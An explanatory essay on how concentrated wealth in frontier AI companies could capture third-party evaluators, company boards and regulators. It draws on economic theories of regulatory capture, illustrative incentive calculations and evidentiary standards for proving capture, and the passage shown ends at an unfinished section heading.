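# How concentrated wealth in AI companies could capture evaluators, boards and regulators

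## What the claim says and how much money is involved

A few companies, known as frontier AI companies, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Three groups can catch a dangerous system before or after its release: the researchers and evaluators who test AI models, the directors who govern the companies, and the officials who write and enforce the law.

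Some critics argue that AI companies have become rich enough to weaken evaluators, boards and regulators. In their account, wealth gathers in a few companies, and those companies, their owners and their investors spend some of it on academic research, testing, ownership stakes and politics. People who depend on that money, or hope for some of it, grow less willing or less able to object. Then one company builds a system with a serious flaw. The evaluators miss the flaw or play it down, the board approves the release, the regulator lacks the power or the will to step in, and nobody corrects it.

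Any step in the argument could be wrong, and the last is the most demanding because it requires evaluators, boards and regulators all to fail over the same system. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three checks misses a serious flaw one time in ten. All three would miss the same flaw one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but up to one time in ten if a single cause makes them fail together. The critics worry that money from the same few companies could be such a cause.

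### What each check is for

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests AI models or reviews a developer's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, publishes its measurements so that governments, companies and the public can base their decisions on evidence. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator like METR can publish what it finds but cannot forbid a release, so its usefulness depends on its access, its staff and its readiness to report bad news. The British and American governments also employ people to test models, at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

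Directors have more direct power, because they can dismiss a chief executive or hold back a product. In an ordinary company they use that power for the shareholders, who usually want growth. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. At Anthropic, a separate trust elects most of the directors. The board is supposed to be able to block decisions from inside the company, even when doing so costs the company money.

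Only public officials can compel an unwilling company to cooperate. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety rules have often followed disasters. Governments reformed drug safety, for example, after inadequate testing of thalidomide led to birth defects and thousands of deaths in the 1960s. This history is only partly reassuring for AI, because METR's staff think that events could move too fast for people to respond once a danger is obvious, in which case rules written after the first disaster would come too late.

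### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which "capture" often means any case where a company gets its way. The definition excludes good laws that companies lobbied for, as well as bad laws that legislators wrote without any help from industry, which are only policy failures.

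If a company lobbies against a testing requirement and legislators then drop it, the company may well have had influence. To call the result capture, a critic has to show that the requirement would have served the public and that legislators would have kept it without the lobbying. Both are hard to show, and the first depends partly on values. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation is for and got 14 different goals.

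The same test applies to evaluators and boards. An evaluator who takes a developer's money has a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias judgement whether or not it does. The evaluator is captured if they soften a true finding because of that tie and the public is harmed as a result. A board with investors on it is open to influence, and it is captured if that influence leads it to release a system it would otherwise have held back, harming the public.

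Wei and colleagues' definition of capture covers strict rules as well as weak ones. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 work founded the modern theory, was thinking of established firms that welcome tough requirements, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. A rich AI company that campaigns for regulation therefore has to pass the same test as one that campaigns against it. The test also applies to those who allege capture. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these allegations are sincere, since companies raise the charge when it suits them.

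Officials still have good reason to consult companies. Developers know how they trained a model, what went wrong in testing and which safeguards are practical, and an official who has never heard any of this will write poor rules. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable for this reason. But von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes regulators who struggle to hire specialists because private employers pay more. If companies become the only source of what regulators know, they gain influence without paying anyone. This is called information capture, but it is a form of influence and does not meet the two-part test until a bad outcome follows.

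*Law Proofing the Future*, a legal paper from March 2026, warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture instead, because they turn to the dominant companies for expertise. This is a reason for people who want AI laws quickly to be cautious, but it is equally a reason to give legislators experts of their own.

### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Birhane and colleagues make the broadest academic version of the claim. Their term "Big AI" covers Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, as well as newer developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they want policymakers to treat the capture of regulation as an emergency. They say their study describes and classifies mechanisms of capture but does not measure how much capture occurs. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a blunter charge in support of a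 rival "People's AI Action Plan". It said the White House's own plan "is written by Big Tech interests", as quoted by Birhane and colleagues.

In July 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today" in a Guardian essay, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*. They think that campaigns against data centres, however justified, put too little pressure on the companies. US companies are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres this year, but Schneier and Sanders believe the companies are really after the value of whole industries, from software to legal services, and that a company pursuing that much money can absorb the loss of many planning disputes. They want taxes on AI computation, state regulation, public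 financing of elections and AI systems under public control.

Schneier and Sanders's best concrete case is Saline township in Michigan, which has about 3,000 people. Local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. This is good evidence that a well-funded developer can wear down a small public body. It is capture only if the data centre leaves the public worse off, and Schneier and Sanders give general reasons on that question but no accounting for Saline itself.

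In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (August 2026) recall that the founders of both companies said they feared what firms such as Google and Meta would do with AI and offered themselves as the trustworthy alternative. They argue that market incentives then turned each company into another corporation protecting its investors' future returns.

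These critics worry about different outcomes. Birhane and colleagues are concerned with privacy, discrimination, elections and consumer protection. Schneier and Sanders are concerned with inequality and political power, and regard much of the talk about catastrophic AI as marketing by AI companies. The fear that people could lose control of an AI system comes instead from organisations such as METR. The full chain therefore joins two worries that different people hold. Proof that AI money sways a planning board or a privacy law would not alone show that it could let a catastrophically dangerous system through.

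Some people also doubt the chain's middle links. Rich companies disagree with one another. Schneier and Sanders themselves report that political committees linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a Democratic congressional primary in New York. They explain this by saying that both companies profit from the idea that their products are uniquely powerful. That may be true, but legislators still hear two different messages. Public opinion can outweigh money, and it leans towards regulation. In a UK survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents said they would need stronger rules to feel comfortable with AI. Regulators also have failings that AI companies did not cause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this last argument, on the grounds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies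 whose livelihoods AI threatens would press a central regulator too.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many disliked how much influence it had. The companies have become much richer since then.

### The sums on each side

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offering raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and about $2 billion to existing shareholders who sold (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, bringing the company's total to $117.6 billion before fees. The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) puts the valuation at $1.5 trillion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. The article's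 headline figure is lower than the final proceeds because it excludes the extra shares that the underwriters later bought.

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its figures come from press reports. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites Bloomberg on the latest round and gives $122 billion for the round in March. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was still trying to complete the latest round, which had a target of $20 billion, at the start of December.

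No separate current figure exists for xAI. SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*), listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion (Mawson, 2026, *Elon Musk raises his $75bn in world record listing*). That valuation covers rockets and satellites as well as AI.

On the government side, the UK's science and technology department, DSIT, allots the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, the real value of which will fall with inflation. In the United States, NIST puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million and wants to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives ask for full funding, gives a slightly lower current figure of $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. Not all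 of the proposed increase would pay for more evaluation, since NIST lists among its aims the global adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors.

The figures for METR's finances come from its US tax filing. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page in a database for grantmakers, lists revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million for 2025, while GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists the same revenue for fiscal 2024. Either way, the figures are probably too low for today, because METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a round of hiring partly funded by donors. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models, which a budget in dollars doesn't include.

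| Organisation | Valuation | Capital raised, or yearly budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $117.6 billion raised in November 2026 | Anthropic; The Irish Times |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $122 billion raised in March 2026; $11 billion in November | Deutscher |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 trillion (June 2026) | $75 billion raised in June 2026 | Mawson; Ruwitch |
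| UK AI Security Institute | – | £60 million a year from 2026/27 | DSIT |
| US CAISI | – | $11.0 million a year | NIST |
| METR | – | $8.2 million spent in a year (2024 or 2025) | Impala |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. A valuation is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and nobody can spend it. Capital raised is cash, but much of it will go on computing. Deutscher cites a report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. The list of checking bodies also leaves out other evaluators and every regulator.

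Even so, influence would cost far less than chips. The three checking bodies together spend about $100 million a year. Anthropic could match that with 0.1% of what it raised in November, which is about $118 million. These figures show what the companies could afford, but they aren't evidence that any company has bought influence.

### Why concentration matters more than wealth

Even if AI creates enormous wealth, that money won't necessarily overwhelm the checks on the industry. If the gains spread widely, governments would collect more tax, and universities and foundations would have more to spend on independent research, so the checks would grow along with the industry. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* treats concentration as a separate worry largely for this reason. The danger it describes is that a small number of people come to control most of the economy's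 purchasing power.

Concentration also gives individual companies more reason to pay for influence. Suppose dropping a safety rule would save the industry $1 billion. In an industry of a thousand equal companies, each would save $1 million and would rather let the others fund the lobbying. If there were only three, each would save more than $300 million, and any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit.

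Concentration also leaves people with fewer alternatives. An evaluator who falls out with one of four or five frontier companies loses access to a large part of what the public needs to know about, whereas one who fell out with one of a thousand developers could test the rest. An official looking for independent experts likewise finds that many of the candidates have worked for the same few companies or would like to.

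Rivalry between the companies softens this to some extent, but the rivals share owners. Microsoft and Nvidia bought stakes in Anthropic in November, and Deutscher lists both among the investors in OpenAI's March round. An investor with a stake in both companies has good reason to dislike a rule that would slow them both, and little reason to care which one wins.

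## How concentrated money can bend judgement without bribery

A company with enough money can shift what officials, evaluators and researchers conclude without bribing any of them. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled several ways this can happen, and readers can follow most of them with simple arithmetic. The dollar amounts and probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI companies.

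### A few large winners against millions of small losers

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Each member of a group is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. This temptation is weaker among three companies than among a thousand, and it is strongest among the public, because each person has very little at stake.

Suppose that weakening a rule would cost 100 million people $5 each and earn five companies $80 million each. The public would lose $500 million and the companies would gain $400 million, leaving the country $100 million worse off. But hardly anyone will spend an evening reading a bill to save $5, while each company would be willing to spend millions to secure $80 million.

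George Stigler built his 1971 theory of regulation on Olson's reasoning. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes organised, well-informed producers facing ignorant, unorganised consumers, and the producers almost certainly win. In Stigler's account, the government has one thing to offer companies, its power to coerce, and they want it used to provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict rival products or fix prices. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, companies offer in return campaign contributions, help with fundraising, jobs for party members, and contracts with politicians' own businesses, such as law firms.

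Stigler went too far when he wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese point out that companies often fight costly rules and lose. Within about a decade of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to explain if regulation is a barrier the industry obtained for itself. Congress also passed environmental and consumer laws that industry opposed.

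Stigler's own evidence was thin too. He found that American states with short railway freight hauls set tighter weight limits on trucks, and took this as a sign that railways were suppressing a competitor on the routes where trucks threatened them most. But sparsely populated states tend to have long hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a regulator who cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that his data could not rule out this public-interest explanation. Anyone who infers capture from the content of an AI law has the same problem.

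Later economists qualified the theory. Sam Peltzman showed in 1976 that a regulator who wants political support will usually give something to each organised group rather than everything to the industry. Olson's logic also predicts that people will organise when each of them has a lot to lose, as with a data centre next door but not the wording of a testing threshold. A rich donor can overcome the public's difficulty in organising by paying for a campaign on its behalf, but the donor then gains influence too.

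### When an official gains by keeping quiet

Stigler treated the government as a single seller. In practice, legislators depend on agencies for information, and an agency can choose what to pass on. The economists Laffont and Tirole centred their theory of capture on this discretion, first in a 1988 working paper and then in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

Their model has a monopoly, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. A low-cost firm would like to pass for a high-cost one, because Congress would then pay it more than it needs. Congress employs the agency to investigate. Sometimes the agency finds proof of the firm's costs and sometimes it finds nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing.

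If the agency buries proof that costs are low, the firm keeps the overpayment. Call this stake Φ. The firm can share some of it with the agency, but sharing is wasteful: each $1 of benefit to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ covers the legal risk, the clumsiness of paying in favours, and the official's own discomfort. Congress can pay the agency s₁ when it produces proof and s₀ when it reports nothing. The agency stays honest if

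(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ.

The firm would have to spend at least its whole stake to make up for the reward the agency loses by staying silent. If the stake is larger than the amount required, the firm can win the agency over and still gain.

Laffont and Tirole regard cash bribes as possible but uncommon. They think the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers is more common. Officials and managers also become friends. A firm can make officials' work easier by not criticising their agency in public, or it can support the elected politicians who have power over the agency. An official influenced by any of these may never think of it as a transaction.

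The size of AI companies matters because a single decision can be worth so much to them. If a decision were worth $1 billion to a developer, and its favours were so inefficient that it had to spend $100 to give an official $1 of benefit, it could still offer benefits worth up to $10 million. To match that, the government would have to reward honesty with at least $10 million, which is nearly the whole yearly budget of CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

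Taken literally, though, the model overstates how easily companies can win officials over. Most officials earn the same salary whatever they report, so s₁ − s₀ is zero and any stake at all should be enough. Since companies often lose, something besides salary must reward honesty. Carrigan and Coglianese mention that many officials believe in their agency's mission. Officials may also want the respect of their profession, or fear how a journalist or a court would judge a buried report. A government can strengthen some of these motives at little expense, for instance by protecting officials who speak up.

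Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce how much the firm stands to gain. In their model, Congress moves towards contracts that reimburse the firm's costs, so a low-cost firm gains less by hiding that its costs are low. The drawback is that a firm whose costs are reimbursed has less reason to cut them. The same logic would favour AI rules that limit how much money depends on any single finding. Much more money depends on whether a model may be released at all than on whether the next 10,000 users may have access this month.

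One of their results suggests that rival lobbies may not cancel each other out. They add environmentalists to the model. This group wants the monopoly to produce less because production pollutes. When Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, it settles for less output from a high-cost firm, so the environmentalists also benefit if the agency hides evidence of those high costs. Congress responds by reducing what they gain from this, which also lets a low-cost firm keep more money. The firm therefore gets richer as the environmentalists become better organised. The result can reverse if Congress is able to shut the firm down, but it shows that opponents may share an interest in keeping the government ignorant. Two AI developers on opposite sides of a bill might likewise both want to keep their models' failure rates on safety tests unpublished.

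The theory concerns the costs of a monopoly, so applying it to safety testing is an analogy. It also assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. And it assumes that the firm and the agency can trust each other to keep an unwritten bargain, even though an official who goes easy on a company this year has no contract promising a job in three years.

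*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that deals with regulators repeatedly, and finds that the firm may do better by promising well-paid jobs than by paying hidden bribes. Everyone can see whom the firm hires, so if lenient officials regularly move into good jobs, their successors learn that leniency is rewarded without anyone having to say so. In the model, it is usually more efficient to make permission for such moves depend on what the official reported while in office than to ban them outright. A total ban also makes it harder for agencies to recruit people who understand the industry.

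### An evaluator who wants the contract renewed

An evaluator that sells its services to developers faces a similar temptation, with next year's fee as the reward. The temptation exists even if the developer makes no threats and is only somewhat more likely to rehire an evaluator whose report it liked.

In an illustrative case, an evaluator has a contract worth $2 million a year. The chance of renewal is 60% if it reports a serious problem plainly and 90% if it shades the finding, perhaps by calling the problem "moderate" or leaving out a borderline test. Shading therefore adds 30% of $2 million, or $600,000, to its expected income. If there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and exposure would cost the evaluator $10 million in lost work and legal bills, the expected loss is $500,000. Shading the finding would then leave the evaluator $100,000 better off on average.

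With a client worth $0.4 million a year, the same change in renewal odds brings in only $0.12 million, while the expected loss is still $0.5 million, so honesty is more profitable. An evaluator with two clients at $2 million each earns the same $4 million as one with ten clients at $0.4 million each, but only the evaluator with two clients has a financial reason to shade. A concentrated industry can therefore weaken its evaluators even if it spends no more on evaluation than a fragmented one would.

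Looking only one renewal ahead understates the temptation. An evaluator who always reports honestly to the $2 million client can expect 1.5 further contracts, worth $3 million. One who shades every time, and loses the client if caught, can expect about 5.9 further contracts, worth $11.8 million. Its 34% chance of eventually being caught has an expected cost of $3.4 million, which leaves $8.4 million. With the $0.4 million client, constant shading brings in only $2.4 million against the same expected cost, so it still loses money.

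Small changes could reverse these conclusions, which is encouraging. In the one-renewal case, honest reporting becomes the better choice for the evaluator if the chance of exposure rises from 5% to anything above 6%. It is also the better choice if the evaluator would give up more than $100,000 to avoid signing a misleading report, as many professionals would. Publishing the test data so that others can repeat the analysis might be enough to change the outcome.

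Concern for its reputation may not keep an evaluator strict, because that depends on who its customers are. The $10 million loss assumes that other clients avoid an evaluator once it has been caught being lenient. The public or an insurer probably would avoid it if they were choosing, but a developer might privately see leniency as a reason to hire it. Credit-rating agencies and company auditors also take their fees from the organisations they judge.

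Competition between evaluators could make matters worse for the same reason. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who opted in would receive some protection from lawsuits over misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost and technical standards, among other things. This could produce better tests, but it would also make it easier for a developer to leave a strict certifier, which widens the gap between 0.6 and 0.9. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the quality of certification would depend heavily on them.

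Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, examine how a government should pay private regulators of AI companies. In their model, a regulator can invest in good tests or save the money and detect nothing. A flat fee fails because a regulator that doesn't invest in tests earns it too. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, because companies can see how thorough their regulator is and behave safely when it is thorough, so a good regulator catches nobody and goes unpaid. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless the government finds that they missed a danger they should have caught. This makes a missed danger expensive, as a higher chance of exposure does in the renewal example. The scheme works only if the government has enough expertise to discover the misses.

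### Changing a field without changing anyone's mind

A funder can also shift the findings of a whole field through the selection effect, even if every researcher stays honest. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year, and half of them use methods that tend to favour the funder's product, so 50 of the 100 papers are favourable. If the funder supports those 50 researchers and their output doubles, the field produces 150 papers a year, of which 100, or two thirds, are favourable, although nobody has changed a result or an opinion.

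The imbalance can grow over time. If new researchers learn their methods from established ones in proportion to how much each publishes, two thirds of the next generation will use the favourable methods. If the funder also doubles the output of those who use them, they will write 80% of that generation's papers and 89% of the following generation's. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume the funder keeps paying for a growing number of people.

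*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), develops this idea from the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors in the 1970s knew that an irregular heartbeat preceded most heart attacks, and some hoped that suppressing it would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, needed only days or weeks because they checked whether the heartbeat became regular. Drug companies funded the researchers who used this faster measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

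Morganroth used the same methods before and after he took industry money. But the funding helped researchers like him publish more, write textbooks and sit on official advisory panels, and their measure became the standard. A large trial in 1989 showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. The drugs are estimated to have killed at least tens of thousands of people. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which supports the view that the companies had selected them rather than corrupted them.

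Holman and Bruner turned the story into a computer simulation of 20 researchers comparing two options, which succeed 50% and 45% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the options look somewhat better or worse than they are. A company funds anyone whose method makes the worse option look more than three percentage points better than it is, and the money lets that person run more trials. Researchers occasionally retire, and newcomers tend to copy the most productive of those who remain. Even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better option.

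The simulation also tested an obvious remedy, a public body that funds the best researchers. This made the problem worse when the body measured merit by productivity, because the company's funding had already made its favoured researchers more productive. It helped only when the body ignored industry-funded trials. Whether public money can balance corporate money therefore depends on how the public body chooses researchers, as well as how much it spends.

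Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows every researcher's bias in advance, which no real company could. They built a model in which the company learns by trial and error whom to fund, and it still disrupted the scientific consensus. A second funder that chose researchers at random made this harder, but the company could still succeed if methods in the field varied enough. They also doubt that a public body could reliably discount industry-funded work, because researchers' disclosures are often incomplete.

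Selection works only if researchers already disagree about methods, and its effect is limited when few of them use the favourable ones. If only 10 of the 100 researchers did, doubling their output would raise their share of papers from 10% to just 18%. A rival funder could restore the original balance by doubling the output of the other side. The effect does not depend on the funder's motives, so a foundation that supported only researchers who expect AI to be catastrophic would tilt the literature in the same way.

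A company can also choose which results officials hear about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that the tobacco industry used. A propagandist picks out honest scientists' results that happen to favour its side and sends them to policymakers, without funding or falsifying any research.

Small studies produce plenty of such results. If a treatment works 55% of the time and the alternative works 50% of the time, about 26% of studies that give the treatment to ten patients will record fewer than five successes. Twenty teams running such studies would give the propagandist around five misleading results in each round. With 1,000 patients per study, less than 0.1% of studies record a success rate below 50%, so the propagandist has almost nothing to send. In many of the simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the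 policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

Policymakers in the model did better when they listened to more scientists and when studies were larger. Adding scientists to the field often made things worse if each policymaker still consulted the same number, because the extra studies produced more flukes. However, the model's policymakers take each result at face value, whereas a competent official would ask who sent it. Weatherall and colleagues also accept that a model cannot establish what happened with tobacco, and they rely on historical evidence for that.

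In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue that technology companies, including AI developers, already influence research through selective funding and publishing, without needing to commit fraud. They stress that technology research is worse placed than most fields because the companies control the data. In the propaganda model, anyone can defeat the misleading small studies by running a large one, but an outside researcher who wants to know how a chatbot affects its users may need the company's permission to run one.

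### Why it matters if the checks weaken together

Each route from money to influence described so far affects one kind of judge at a time. The average quality of the judges is a poor guide to how often all of them will fail on the same system.

Suppose evaluators, directors and regulators each miss a serious danger 18% of the time, and their failures are independent. All three would then miss the same danger about 0.6% of the time (0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18).

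Now suppose there is a 20% chance that one funder has weakened all three. Each misses 50% of dangers if the funder has weakened them and 10% otherwise. The average miss rate is still 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). But all three now miss the same danger in about 2.6% of cases (0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8 × 0.1³), more than four times as often as before. Nearly all of these joint failures happen when the funder has weakened all three.

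| Illustrative case | Average miss rate of each check | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 18% | 0.6% |
| 20% chance that one funder has weakened all three | 18% | 2.6% |
| Three unrelated funders, each with a 20% chance of weakening one check | 18% | 0.6% |
| One funder, who can reach only two of the checks | 18% for two, 10% for the other | 0.6% |
| One funder, whose influence raises the miss rate only from 10% to 20% | 12% | 0.2% |

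The case of three unrelated funders isolates the effect of concentration. Each check is as likely to be weakened as it is with a single funder, and by as much, but the weaknesses rarely coincide. The danger is much smaller even though the total influence is the same. This is the best argument for worrying more about a few very rich companies than about an equally rich but divided industry.

Someone who inspected only the evaluators, or only the boards, would measure the same 18% whether or not a common funder existed. To detect one, they would have to check whether the failures happened at the same time and whether the money came from the same source.

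Keeping just one check out of the funder's reach brings joint failures back down to about 0.6%, even if the other two remain exposed. A government short of money might therefore do better to protect one institution thoroughly than to protect all of them a little. Mild influence also does only mild harm. If a weakened check misses 20% of dangers instead of 50%, all three fail in about 0.24% of cases, compared with 0.17% if checks with the same average miss rate failed independently.

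Everything here depends on the 20% and 50% figures, and nobody knows the true values. A single company may rarely have leverage over its evaluators, directors and regulators at once, and its rivals have a strong incentive to expose it if it does. But checks can also fail together for reasons unrelated to money. If the evaluators, the board and the regulator all rely on the same tests, and those tests don't cover a particular flaw, all three will miss it, however honest and well funded they are.

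## What would show that money changed a decision

A company may have the means and motive to sway an official, and the official may still decide on the merits. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) compare the problem to a murder inquiry. If a son quarrelled bitterly with his father days before the father was killed, the police should take an interest in the son, but a court shouldn't convict him because of the quarrel. Carpenter and Moss think many claims of capture rest on evidence no better than this.

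### Carpenter and Moss's test

They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

They write mainly about industry but accept that unions and activists can also skew rules in their own favor. The test therefore also applies to a foundation that campaigns for strict AI laws.

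In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, Coglianese argues that everyone seems to see capture somewhere partly because people often disagree about the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld as the benchmark. An agency departs from that benchmark if it enforces a law more gently than Congress intended. The benchmark is less helpful when people disagree about what the law should say, as they often do with AI. A critic then has to propose a specific standard, such as "developers should report dangerous test results within a week", and defend it. Evaluators are easier to judge, because the benchmark is whether their report describes the model accurately.

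An official might go easy on a developer in the hope of a job there, even though nobody at the company had planned it. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because their definition requires intent. Wei and colleagues' definition requires industry influence but not a plan, so it could cover this case if the public suffered. The broader definition is more useful when the question is whether a dangerous system gets released, and intent then matters mainly as evidence of cause.

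Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard of proof may be strict enough to miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. Even their closest match, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate US airlines, comes without firm proof that the airlines' actions caused the board's decisions. The law professor Sidney Shapiro would set a lower standard. In a panel discussion covered by The Regulatory Review, he argued that an agency's frequent adoption of industry-friendly rules "raises at least an inference of capture". That inference seems enough to justify opening an investigation, but not enough to conclude that capture occurred.

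### Strong and weak capture

Capture is weak if special interests have made a rule worse but the public is still better off than with no rule. It is strong if the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it completely.

Suppose a law on AI testing would bring the public a net gain of $6 billion. If developers persuade legislators to narrow it and the public loses $3 billion as a result, the capture is weak, because the law still leaves the public $3 billion better off. If the public loses $8 billion, the capture is strong, because the public is $2 billion worse off than it would be without the law. Legislators have reason to start again only if the capture is strong. Otherwise, they should repair the law.

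Whether capture counts as weak or strong depends on how good the rule was to begin with, as well as on how far companies bent it. If the law's net gain had been only $1 billion, lobbying that cost the public $2 billion would count as strong capture, even though it did less damage than the weak capture above. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, therefore use a separate term, pervasive capture, for undue influence that has bent a rule a long way. They suspect that both strong and pervasive capture are rare. Carpenter blurs the distinction in ProMarket, where he uses "strong" for policy that industry effectively writes and carries out itself.

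The distinction between weak and strong capture is less helpful when companies prevent a rule altogether, because its baseline is having no rule. Blocking the testing bill would cost the public the whole $6 billion, but there would be no law to classify as weakly or strongly captured. This is a serious gap for AI, since most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about rules that were too weak or missing. Carpenter and Moss do have a term, "corrosive capture", for influence that leaves regulation looser than legislators intended or the public interest requires.

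### Evidence that shows less than it seems to

A rule can match a company's wishes because the company shaped it, because officials already agreed, or because the company wanted something sensible. The AI Now Institute said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House's AI plan. A close match between the plan and the companies' requests would not prove this, because an administration that already wanted light regulation could have produced the same plan by itself.

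Historians have inferred improper influence from the fact that a decision benefited an industry. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and later writers assumed that established stations had secretly arranged the refusal to keep out competitors. According to Moss and Carpenter, there is no evidence that the stations exerted improper influence. They had little need to, because every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

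A regulator may cite a company's argument without having acted on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments to protect themselves in court. An agency could therefore quote OpenAI's submission at length in a future AI rule even if the submission had no effect on the binding text.

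Spending is also weak evidence unless someone has measured its effect. Wei and colleagues report that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. This shows how hard companies were trying to influence policy, but companies also hire lobbyists when legislators become interested in regulating them, so a rise in lobbying could accompany tougher rules as easily as weaker ones. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of large US companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what their political action committees give each year. That estimate doesn't measure what the donations achieved.

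A tie to a company also does not prove bias, though people tend to treat it as if it did. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of 295 papers in leading journals had at least one author with a disclosable tie to a technology company, but this does not show that half the findings favor the companies. A tie can even make someone stricter. Law firms that defend companies against the US financial regulator, the SEC, tend to hire its harsher prosecutors, according to research cited in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018). A government tester who hopes to work at OpenAI might likewise try to impress the company by finding flaws that others missed.

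### When money seems to have failed

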